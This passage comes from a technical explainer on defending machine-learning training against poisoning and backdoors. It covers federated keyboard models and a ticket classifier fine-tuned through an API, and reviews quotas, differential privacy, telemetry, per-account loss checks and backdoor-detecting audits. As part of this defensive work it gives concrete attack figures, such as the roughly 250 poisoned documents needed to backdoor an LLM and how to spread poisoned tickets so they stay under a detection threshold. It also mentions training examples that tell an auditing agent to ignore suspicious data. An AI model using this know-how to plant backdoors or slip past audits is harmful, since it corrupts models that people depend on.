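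In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds per round, while ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341. Ma and colleagues estimated ACORN-robust's computing time because its developers never implemented it. Armadillo was designed for small models and tested on nothing larger than the 16,000 numbers in the table. Each number takes 32 bytes in the upload, so the next-word model would need about 45 MB per phone, compared with roughly 4.5 MB for ACORN-detect. Armadillo's privacy guarantee also assumes that the server follows the protocol.

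For now, these proofs suit models with tens of thousands of weights better than the keyboard's.

### Small updates and rare inputs

Even a perfectly enforced bound allows some backdoors. Wang and colleagues studied backdoors for inputs that are valid but rarely appear in anyone's training data. In one example, a next-word prediction model completes sentences about Athens with negative words.

They proved that if a small change to an input can fool a model, a small change to the weights can have the same effect. The connection is easiest to see in a model whose first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a table of weights $W$. Suppose that adding $\delta$ to the input fools the model. The attacker can leave the input alone and change the weights to

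$$W' = W + \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W'x = W(x + \delta)$$

If $\delta$ is small, so is the change to the weights. For a different input $z$, the layer's output shifts by $W\delta\,(x^\top z)/\|x\|^2$, which is close to zero if $z$ is nearly orthogonal to $x$. The backdoor can therefore leave the layer's output on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

Honest clients also do little to remove malicious behaviour that is triggered by rare text. Suppose an attacker teaches a keyboard to suggest an insult after the name of a small company. Few phones hold sentences that mention the company, so little honest training counteracts the attack, and small hostile changes can build up over many rounds. An insult after "good" would meet more resistance, because thousands of phones hold sentences in which other words follow "good".

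Lycklama and colleagues observed this with handwritten digits, with one hostile client among the 30 in every round. Under a norm bound, an attack meant to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. The same attack on sevens written in the European style, which were rare in the data, succeeded 50% of the time after 75 rounds. Adding a small pattern of pixels to ordinary sevens made them unusual too, and the attack then worked despite the bound.

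An attacker can do this without tampering with the app. Training on mislabelled examples also planted these backdoors, though often less effectively than manipulating the updates directly. In the keyboard example, about 78% of rounds would include at least one of the attacker's 50 phones. Each phone could prove that its update was within the bound.

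## Limiting how much each contributor can supply

A norm bound limits the length of each update, but an attacker can still send many updates or train on many poisoned examples. Engineers can limit both with quotas, which cap how much data one contributor may supply or how many training rounds it may join. Quotas don't require access to gradients, so a customer of a fine-tuning API can use them too. For example, the ticket company can cap the number of tickets it keeps from each account when it prepares its training file.

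### How a cap changes a weighted average

Federated averaging weights each client by its number of examples. Suppose 100 clients take part in a round. Of these, 99 have 100 examples each, and one has 10,000. The large client's share of the average is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{99 \times 100 + 10{,}000} \approx 50\%$$

If the engineers cap every client at 200 examples, twice the usual amount, the share falls to

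$$\frac{200}{99 \times 100 + 200} \approx 2\%$$

An ordinary client has about 1% of the weight. The cap also helps when several clients are large. Five clients with 10,000 examples each would have 84% of the weight without the cap and 9.5% with it.

The engineers can let the client train on all 10,000 examples but count it as having 200, which limits only its weight. Or they can have it train on just 200, which also reduces the number of gradient steps, so its update will usually be smaller. With batches of ten, one pass then takes 20 steps instead of 1,000. Either way, the model learns less from honest people who type a lot.

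### Who counts the examples

The ticket company can itself count the tickets from each account. In federated learning, the server cannot see the data and usually relies on each client to report how much it has. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that a client can exploit this by lying.

A client with 100 examples could claim to have 10,000 and get half the weight. The server can prevent this by capping every reported count, as *Towards Realistic Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Portnoy and Hendler, 2020) proposed. The paper also showed that the method can work with a random sample of the clients' counts.

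A cap does not help if a client with very little data claims to have the usual amount. Shi and colleagues tested this with 20 clients on CIFAR-10. Honest clients had 2,500 images each and attackers had 100, but all of them received equal weight. With eight attackers, accuracy fell by 20% under two rules that discard outlying updates. Attacks that flipped labels or reversed updates reduced it by only 2% to 5%. The attackers trained normally on their 100 images, so honest clients with equally little data would presumably do similar damage if they received equal weight. An attacker is unlikely to control 40% of the phones that train a keyboard model, but many ordinary phones hold little text.

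Engineers can also avoid using counts. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained models for Gboard, its phone keyboard. Each phone shortened its update if it exceeded a maximum length, and the server gave all the updates equal weight. A phone therefore gained nothing by lying about how much text it held. This also works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum. The drawback is that a phone with three sentences can count as much as one with 300.

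The server can also learn the clients' weights during training, as in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025). This method caps each client's weight too. To exclude 10 of 100 clients, the server sets the cap at 1/90, and the 90 clients it keeps receive equal weight. But the server has to choose a weight for each client separately, which is hard to combine with secure aggregation.

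### Caps and untargeted poisoning

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) tested how much damage poisoning does under conditions closer to those of real phone systems. They studied untargeted attacks, which try to lower the model's overall accuracy, on three datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Average examples per client | Clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
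| FEMNIST | Recognising handwritten letters and digits | 34,000 | About 20 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying small colour images | 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Purchase | Classifying shopping records | 5,000 | About 37 | 25 |

Earlier research often assumed that attackers controlled a quarter or more of the clients. For a keyboard with a billion installations, a quarter would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% (a million of these phones) a realistic maximum for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% (100,000 phones) for those who also break into the software and alter updates. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million, before the cost of altering the software.

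The researchers poisoned the data by giving examples wrong labels. They varied the size of each attacker's poisoned dataset from 1 to 10,000 times the average client's, although they consider anything above 100 times unrealistic because phones can process only limited data in a round. Training on more mislabelled data produced updates with larger norms, which did more harm.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, poisoned datasets up to 1,000 times the average size did negligible damage to the finished model, even with plain averaging and 1% of clients compromised. With plain averaging, however, the damage varied between datasets and was not always negligible. They conclude that limiting the size of each client's dataset is a "highly effective (yet simple) defense" against untargeted data poisoning.

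The evidence for the cap is indirect, because the experiments varied the size of the poisoned dataset but did not compare training with and without a cap. If poisoned datasets 1,000 times the average size do negligible damage, a cap at 100 times the average can add little protection in those cases.

The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the damage to FEMNIST with plain averaging:

| Attack | Compromised clients | Accuracy loss in the introduction | Accuracy loss in the results section |
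|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 0.1% | 2 points | About 5 points |
| Altered updates | 0.01% | 10 points | About 2 points |

The paper reports a 5-point accuracy loss from poisoned datasets of 20,000 examples, about 1,000 times the average, but later states that datasets of that size do negligible damage. If the 5-point figure is correct, a cap is more useful than the later result suggests. The paper is better evidence that damage grows with the amount of poisoned data than it is for any particular accuracy loss.

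Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to random selection. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and each round uses 50, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised client. Google's keyboard rounds typically use at least 6,500 phones, so about half of them would include a compromised phone. A larger round reduces each phone's influence only if something limits the length of its update. With norm bounding, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point at realistic shares of compromised clients.

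In another simulation, 50 organisations, such as banks, trained a model together, each using data from many users. Data poisoning had almost no effect, even with plain averaging. An organisation can also inspect its users' data and remove unusually large contributions, which the keyboard's engineers cannot do.

These results do not cover backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though it barely affects overall accuracy. They also assume that the service prevents attackers from creating large numbers of fake accounts. Without that protection, an attacker could get around any cap by opening more accounts.

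### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination three times. Including extra runs that used half or twice as much text for the two smaller sizes, they trained 72 models.

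Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work.

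Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

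Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They also used OpenAI's API to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to the formula they fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed, although other formulas might fit nearly as well.

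The learning rate had a larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering OpenAI's learning rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90. Fine-tuning customers can usually change this setting, but a lower rate also slows learning from clean examples.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples. Later training also weakened some of them. After GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned a backdoor that made it switch to German, training it on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

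The results are compatible with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues because the attackers have different goals. Poisoned data lowers overall accuracy only if it outweighs honest data on ordinary inputs. A backdoor's trigger rarely appears in honest data, so adding more honest examples does little to counteract the backdoor.

### Percentage quotas and absolute caps

Quotas set as a percentage of the dataset therefore offer little protection against backdoors. Suppose the ticket company lets each account supply up to 0.1% of the training file. With 40,000 tickets, the limit is 40 per account. If the file grows to a million tickets, the limit becomes 1,000, and one account could supply more than enough poisoned tickets for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

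An absolute cap does not grow with the file. If a backdoor needs $m$ poisoned examples and each account can supply at most $c$, the attacker needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{m}{c} \right\rceil$$

accounts, where the half brackets mean rounding up. The table uses 90 and 250 as example values of $m$. The last column shows the most tickets the company could keep from its 2,000 accounts.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed for 90 examples | Accounts needed for 250 examples | Most tickets kept |
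|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 13 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 18 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 45 | 125 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 250 | 2,000 |

The attacker in the earlier example has 20 accounts, so a cap of five tickets per account would still allow 100 poisoned tickets. A cap of two would allow only 40, fewer than the 50 to 90 examples needed in the GPT-3.5 Turbo tests, but the company would have to discard at least 90% of its data. That may be acceptable if the base model can learn the urgency levels from a few thousand tickets.

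A low cap protects the classifier by reducing the number of poisoned tickets. The attacker's share of the file stays at about 1% or more, because honest accounts also average 20 tickets. The cap also shrinks the honest data, but this should not help the attacker much, since Souly and colleagues needed similar numbers of poisoned examples for small and large files. The number needed to backdoor the ticket classifier could be quite different, though, so the company would have to test it by planting its own backdoors.

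A cap works only if new accounts are expensive or hard to get. Getting 45 accounts could cost a lot if each requires a paid contract, but almost nothing if anyone can open a free trial. If free trials are available, the company should leave trial accounts out of the training data or apply the cap to each paying business. For the keyboard, attestation makes extra contributors more expensive, because an attacker who cannot imitate phones in software has to buy them.

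Phones may still be too cheap for the cap to stop a backdoor. With a cap of five sentences per phone, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned sentences would have to buy 50 phones, for about $1,250. This cost does not rise as the keyboard gains users, because the number of phones needed, $m/c$, does not depend on the number of honest contributors. Souly and colleagues did not test federated learning, where limits on update length and averaging over thousands of phones may raise the number of poisoned sentences needed.

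### How often a phone can take part

Engineers need to limit how many rounds each contributor joins as well as how many examples it supplies, because the same examples can be used again in every round. A phone that holds five poisoned sentences and takes part in eight rounds can train on each sentence eight times, for a total of 40 uses, even if it makes only one pass per round.

In Google's older system, a timer on each Gboard phone limited it to one contribution in a fixed period, such as 144 hours. The table shows the result for four next-word models that Xu and colleagues describe.

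| Model | Waiting period | Training rounds | Most rounds for one phone | Shortest gap between a phone's rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 48 hours | 530 | 8 | 54 rounds |
| German, Germany | 48 hours | 930 | 4 | 212 rounds |
| Spanish, Spain | 144 hours | 1,900 | 3 | 526 rounds |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 144 hours | 3,600 | 3 | 909 rounds |

Small populations make strict limits harder. If each round used 6,500 new phones from a population of a million, the server would run out of new phones after about 153 rounds. Xu and colleagues estimate that 830,000 phones were available for the model for Portugal, compared with 16.6 million for Brazil.

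The engineers introduced these limits for privacy. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates Google's first production model with a formal differential privacy guarantee to February 2022. The model predicted the next word in Spanish and had a privacy loss of 0.81 on the zCDP scale, where lower values mean stronger privacy. Each phone could contribute once every 24 hours. Xu and colleagues later trained a new version with a 144-hour wait, which reduced the privacy loss to 0.35 and slightly improved the model.

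The same limits restrict poisoning, but only on phones that enforce them. An attacker who alters the app can ignore the timer. Google also lets phones take part anonymously, so the server cannot easily detect that one has returned too soon.

Google's newer system schedules participation on the server after the phones have uploaded their data. Daly and colleagues compared it with the older system for one English model at 5,000 rounds. With the newer system, the maximum number of rounds a phone could take part in fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between a phone's turns rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. In a live test, a model trained with the newer system worked about as well as the existing model, with a third of the privacy loss.

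### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits the influence of hostile contributors as well as honest ones. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one contributor's data, and let $S$ be any set of possible outcomes of training. A training method $M$ satisfies differential privacy if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

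The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding it. Here $S$ could be the set of all models that contain a particular backdoor. If $\delta$ is small enough to ignore, adding one attacker can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Applying the same limit once for each of $k$ attackers gives a factor of

$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

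In a 2024 review, Daly and colleagues report values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard models, with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. The table shows the limit at $\varepsilon = 1$, near the bottom of that range, and at $\varepsilon = 13.69$, the top. Both limits assume that training without attackers would produce the backdoor by chance once in a million runs.

| Hostile phones | Largest factor at ε = 1 | Highest probability of a backdoor at ε = 1 | Highest probability at ε = 13.69 |
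|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% | No useful limit |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2% | No useful limit |
| 14 | 1.2 million | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At the upper end, one phone could multiply the probability by about 880,000. Even at $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee gives no useful limit on the influence of an attacker with 50 phones. These are upper limits, and the actual influence may be far smaller. Hong and colleagues found that DP-SGD made some poisoning attacks harder even at settings too loose to give meaningful privacy.

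Google's training method also suggests that a few phones have less influence than the limit allows. Xu and colleagues clipped each phone's update to a maximum length $C$ and added random noise with a standard deviation of $7C$ to the sum. One phone could therefore push the sum in any direction by at most a seventh of the noise's standard deviation. But hostile updates in the same direction build up over many rounds, while random noise partly cancels out. This is another reason to limit how often each phone takes part.

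Xu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers "well-behaved clients", meaning those that follow the algorithm and the participation limits. This is enough for privacy, because a phone that breaks the rules does not weaken the protection of other people's data. However, the guarantee may not limit poisoning by an altered app, which might skip the clipping or contribute too often. It does limit the influence of an attacker who types poisoned sentences into the genuine keyboard.

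Quotas also make differential privacy more useful for data that engineers hold themselves. If the ticket company ran DP-SGD on rented machines, the usual guarantee would cover a single ticket. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an account with 20 tickets could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, about 485 million. If the company kept only two tickets per account, the factor would be at most $e^2$, about 7.4.

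## Telemetry and tests of the finished model

Quotas and differential privacy limit what an attacker can do, but they do not show whether an attack has taken place. Engineers can look for signs of an attack in telemetry, the measurements a training run produces, such as loss, errors, timing and memory use. They can also test the finished model before releasing it.

### What engineers can observe

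The table draws on documentation from Google Cloud and Thinking Machines, on AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* and on OpenAI's *Checkpoints*. The last two rows cover systems that run on phones, one built by Bonawitz and colleagues at Google and the other by Paulik and colleagues at Apple.

| System | Measurements | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Loss, token accuracy, number of predicted tokens | One training step |
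| OpenAI fine-tuning | Loss, token accuracy | One checkpoint |
| Bedrock | Loss, perplexity | One training step |
| Tinker | Log-probability of the correct token | One token |
| Google's 2019 phone system | Errors, timing, memory use, phone model, software version | One phone's training session |
| Apple's phone system | Errors, timing, number of stored records | One phone, without its identity |

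Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it adds no information to Bedrock's loss figures. Google and OpenAI can also report loss and accuracy on a validation file, and Bedrock reports validation figures for some jobs. Only Tinker gives the ticket company a figure for each ticket. The other hosted services report averages over many tickets, which 400 poisoned examples in a file of 40,000 hardly change.

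The phone systems mostly measure whether training runs as intended. For instance, Google's engineers learned from logs that phones were training when they should not have been, and that far more phones were dropping out than expected. To judge the model's quality, they received summaries of each round, such as means and approximate medians.

### Google's event strings

Google's phones log an event at every stage of a training session, and the system writes each session as a short string of symbols. Bonawitz and colleagues give two examples of failed sessions:

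- `-v[]+*` means that the phone checked in (`-`), downloaded the plan (`v`), started training (`[`), finished training (`]`), started uploading (`+`) and hit an error (`*`). The model trained successfully, so the likely cause is the network.
- `-v[*` means that the error came just after training started. This points to a problem with the model or the plan.

Dashboards count how often each string occurs, and automatic monitors raise an alert when a measurement changes sharply. If the keyboard's engineers added gradient clipping and `-v[*` became much more common on phones with old software, they would suspect that the old software lacked an operator. If a defence made training too slow, more sessions would end in `#` (the server rejected the upload) or `!` (the session was interrupted).

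Engineers cannot tell from the strings whether a defence works. A phone produces `-v[]+^`, the string for a successful session, even if clipping has silently failed or the phone is full of poisoned sentences.

### Apple's record counts

Apple's phones report how many records each application has stored. Apple uses these counts to estimate how many phones have enough data for a task, but engineers could also use them to choose a quota. If 99% of phones hold fewer than 500 sentences, a quota of 500 would affect few honest users.

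Engineers could also detect some attacks from the counts. If 50 phones suddenly reported 10,000 sentences each, the engineers would know something had changed, but they could not exclude those phones because Apple removes device and user identifiers from the reports. An attacker could also avoid detection by keeping each phone's count normal or altering the app to report a false one.

### Comparing loss by account

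The ticket company knows which account sent each ticket, so it can look for accounts that teach the model something unusual. Suppose it retrains every three months on a fresh file of 40,000 tickets. It can score each account's tickets with the previous model, which has never seen them, and again with the new model. For account $a$ with $n_a$ tickets, the average fall in loss is

$$F_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a}\left(L_i^{\text{old}} - L_i^{\text{new}}\right)$$

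A large fall means that the account's labels surprised the old model and that the new model has learned them. The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| Tickets | Loss with old model | Loss with new model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical account | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hospital with terse messages | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Attacker's account | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Whole file, 1% from the attacker | 0.525 | 0.398 | 0.127 |

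In the last row, which is based on the assumption that all other accounts are typical, the attack is nearly invisible, and the new model's overall loss is slightly lower than it would be without the attacker. If loss is measured separately for each account, a rule that flags any fall greater than 1 would catch the attacker without flagging the hospital.

An attacker could get around the rule by mixing poisoned tickets with honest ones. If $k$ of an account's 20 tickets are poisoned, its average fall is

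$$\frac{2.8k + 0.1(20-k)}{20}$$

which passes 1 only when $k$ reaches 7. The attacker could therefore put six poisoned tickets in each of 20 accounts, 120 in all. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would limit the attacker to three per account, or 60 in total, but would flag more honest accounts. If the fall for a single honest ticket has a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over 20 tickets has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A threshold of 0.6 would then flag around five of the 2,000 accounts by chance, and more in practice because accounts differ. Five accounts would mean reading only 100 tickets, so the lower threshold seems worthwhile.

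The rule would also miss two other attacks. If the attacker puts the trigger phrase only in tickets that really are urgent, both models will have a low loss on them. And if the attacker had already poisoned the previous file, the old model may have learned the backdoor, so the loss would fall only slightly.

Deep Partition Aggregation can avoid the second problem. If the company has trained 50 models on separate parts of the data and kept each account's tickets in one part, at least 30 of the models were trained without any tickets from the attacker's 20 accounts. The median loss across all 50 should therefore still be high on tickets with false labels.

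Computing these losses requires Tinker or a similar service. With a fine-tuning API that returns only answers, the company could send every ticket to both models and count how many labels each gets right. This takes 80,000 calls and gives a rougher measure.

### Small losses of accuracy

Engineers rarely know how accurate their model would have been without poisoning. Google's first production next-word model ranked the correct word first 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the older model. If poisoning had lowered the new model's figure from 17.4% to 16.4%, engineers would still have seen an improvement over the older model.

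Random error hides small losses too. If the ticket classifier labels 91% of 2,000 test tickets correctly, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point loss could easily be chance. The difficulty of the tickets also changes from quarter to quarter as customers write about new products and faults.

Even a real difference may have an innocent cause. Apple estimated that its speech recogniser got 13.1% of words wrong on users' phones, one percentage point more than on a central test set. Paulik and colleagues traced the gap to recordings that contained only background noise, which had been removed from the central set.

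AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* advises engineers to compare each new model with earlier versions on the same test data and look for drops in performance in specific areas. This helps if only the new model is poisoned, but the comparison could show no difference if the earlier versions contain the same poison.

### Private telemetry

Telemetry from phones can itself reveal private information, so engineers may want totals without any readable individual reports. One method is to add noise on the phone. Suppose the engineers want to know how many of 10,000 phones hold more than 1,000 sentences:

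1. Each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads, it answers truthfully.
2. On tails, it tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails.
3. The engineers expect 2,500 yes answers from the second toss alone. They subtract these from the total and double the rest.

If 200 phones really hold that many sentences, the expected number of yes answers is 2,600. Each phone sends a yes with probability 75% if the true answer is yes and 25% if it is no. A single answer is therefore only weak evidence about the phone's owner, and the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

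The noise protects an attacker equally well. Fifty hostile phones with large stores of text would add about 25 yes answers to a total that varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 43. Apple also adds noise to model updates on the phone, and its server adds more to the combined model.

Another method splits each number into two shares, each random on its own, and sends them to different servers. With arithmetic that wraps around at 100, a phone with the value 7 might send 58 to one server and 49 to the other, since 58 + 49 = 107, which wraps around to 7.

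| Phone | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 58 | 49 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 82 |
| 3 | 12 | 90 | 22 |
| Sum, wrapped at 100 | 22 | 69 | 53 |

The servers publish only their sums, 69 and 53, which add up to 22 because the arithmetic wraps around at 100. This total is exact, but nobody can trace any part of it to one phone unless the servers collude. As with secure aggregation, the phones would also need to prove that their values fall within a permitted range.

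With either method, engineers can compare large groups, such as countries or phone models, but cannot apply the ticket company's rule to individual contributors.

### Held-out data and federated evaluation

The simplest test of a finished model uses held-out data, which was not used in training. The ticket company should choose its test tickets by account, so that no account has tickets in both the training and test files, and check the labels by hand to keep poisoned tickets out of the test.

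Google Cloud can automatically evaluate a model after a tuning job or, according to its *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*, after each checkpoint. Both features are in preview. The service saves roughly one checkpoint per epoch, or about ten in longer jobs, so engineers can see when a change in behaviour first appeared.

OpenAI's customers have to arrange more of this testing themselves. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's Evals platform and directs customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

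The keyboard's engineers can use federated evaluation, in which phones test the model on their own held-out data and return only the scores. Google's system can alternate between training and evaluation, or compare two models. Apple uses federated evaluation to test candidate models on past interactions and pick the promising ones before any user sees their output.

The scores are noisy, so Apple needed a lot of data to get a stable estimate. Its estimated error rate for speech recognition was 14.4% on 10,000 requests, 13.2% on 100,000 and 13.1% on 300,000. Attackers can also report false scores from phones they control, although using the median limits the effect.

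Averages are poor at revealing backdoors. If the keyboard suggests an insult only after the name of one small company, few phones will hold a sentence containing that name, so the average will barely change.

### Live comparison, staged release and rollback

A live comparison, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, can show effects that the loss does not predict. Apple twice tuned how an app chose news articles for its users. The prediction loss fell by 86% the first time and 23% the second, but people read about 2% more articles per day both times. The two runs defined a successful prediction differently, so their losses are not directly comparable.

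The ticket company can test the new model without exposing customers to it by letting the old model set the urgency of incoming tickets while the new one labels the same tickets in the background. If 1,000 tickets arrive each day and the models disagree on 3% of them, the engineers would have 30 tickets a day to read. If the attacker sent a ticket containing the trigger during this trial, it would probably be among those 30, because the old model would label it routine and the new one would label it urgent. A patient attacker would wait until the trial ended, so the company should keep running the old model on a sample of tickets after the release.

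In a staged release, engineers might give the new keyboard model to 1% of phones, then 10%, then all of them. This limits the damage from a fault that users notice quickly, but a rare trigger may not appear in the early stages. If one user in 10,000 types the targeted company's name in a given week, about one person would see the insult in a week's trial on 10,000 phones.

Engineers also need a way to return to an earlier model. AWS recommends keeping versions of the data and the model. On Google's service, a customer can make an earlier checkpoint the default, and the job's main endpoint then uses it. This helps if the model trained for too long, but it may not remove a backdoor, because even the checkpoint after the first epoch was trained on nearly every poisoned ticket once. The ticket company would need a model from before the attack, and the provider must still be running that model.

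### Searching for backdoors through queries

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor unless they happen to contain the trigger. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried to make models produce their own triggers. Their method, self-feeding, starts with an ordinary question and uses each answer as the next prompt. The answers tend to drift towards the fine-tuning data, which contains the trigger.

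They tested six open-weight models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights, after fine-tuning each on backdoors from 11 categories of attack. They gave each model 20 starting questions and continued for up to ten steps:

- Self-feeding found backdoors in five of the six models.
- It succeeded from 19.2% of the starting questions, or 23 of 120. Repeating the same question succeeded for only one of the 120.
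- Of its 25 alarms, 23 were correct, a precision of 92%.
- Stopping after four steps still found backdoors in the same five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

If every question had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 questions would reveal a backdoor almost 99% of the time. No question revealed the sixth model's backdoor, so the chance of success depends on the model. All six models contained backdoors, so these figures give little evidence of how often the test would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

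Self-feeding also requires a way to recognise malicious output. The backdoors in the experiment produced explicitly malicious text, whereas the ticket classifier's backdoor produces "urgent", which is a normal answer. Feeding that word back into the classifier probably wouldn't lead to the trigger phrase.

Hasan and Hossain also describe BAIT, an earlier method that searches for the text a backdoor would make the model write. BAIT did well in tests on 153 models, but it needs the model's next-token probabilities as well as its answers. No such method can guarantee a clean model, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find.

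### Auditing agents

An automated auditor can use the training file to decide what to test. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

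Researchers tested 13 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, eight with malicious data and five with harmless data. The attacks included backdoors, subliminal learning and training a model to answer harmful requests in a cipher. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of more than 1,400 audits.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate with 1% false alarms | Detection rate with no false alarms |
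|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| Training data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole file and Python code | 56.2% | 6.2% |
| Ten audits with training data and questions, then a final audit | 50.7% | 49.4% |

The adapted benchmark helped because many of the models misbehaved only under particular conditions. In one audit, the agent learned a cipher from three training examples and used it to ask a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered the question. In another audit, the agent found a backdoor's trigger in the data and confirmed that the trigger worked. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect.

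The false alarm rates are uncertain because they come from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so a rate of 1% is a single false alarm. Some of the alarms also had a basis in fact. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent would catch about 56 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. The agent is therefore better suited to choosing jobs for closer inspection than to blocking them automatically. An audit with training data and questions cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average.

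Egler and colleagues failed to distract the auditing agent with irrelevant data, but they warn that a skilled attacker might mislead it, for instance by adding examples that tell it to ignore anything suspicious.

The ticket company could run such an agent, since it has the training file and can query both models. The agent would need different instructions, because the company's attacker wants a false urgency label rather than an answer to a harmful request. It could look for phrases that a few accounts use mainly in urgent tickets, add them to routine tickets and check whether the label changes. The keyboard's engineers could not give an agent their users' text, and in the experiment the agent did worst without training data.

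### Tests that need the weights

Some tests examine the weights without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute five statistics for each of four kinds of attention weights in an adapter and give the 20 numbers to a simple classifier. It separated poisoned from harmless adapters with 100% accuracy on three families of small models. However, the classifier learns from known poisoned adapters, so it might miss a new kind of attack.

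A customer of Google's or Amazon's fine-tuning API cannot use this test because the provider keeps the adapter, but the keyboard's engineers have their model's weights.

| Test | What it needs | Ticket company, using a fine-tuning API | Keyboard's engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out evaluation | Answers and labelled data | Yes | Yes, on users' phones |
| Self-feeding | Answers and a way to recognise malicious ones | Yes, but unsuited to labels | Yes |
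| BAIT | Probabilities of possible next tokens | Only if the service returns them | Yes |
| Auditing agent | Training data and answers from both models | Yes | Not with the training data |
| Adapter statistics | The adapter's weights | No | Only if they train adapters |
| Neural Cleanse | The model's weights and clean data | No | Possibly, with proxy data |

The provider has the weights and could run the last two tests for its customers.

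## Training inside attested server hardware

Google's newer system for Gboard computes gradients on servers instead of phones. Phones upload encrypted training data, and only a program that Google has published in advance can decrypt it. Gboard's engineers still never see what users type, but they can now run defences that need more memory than a phone has or that inspect each contribution.

### What the hardware hides and proves

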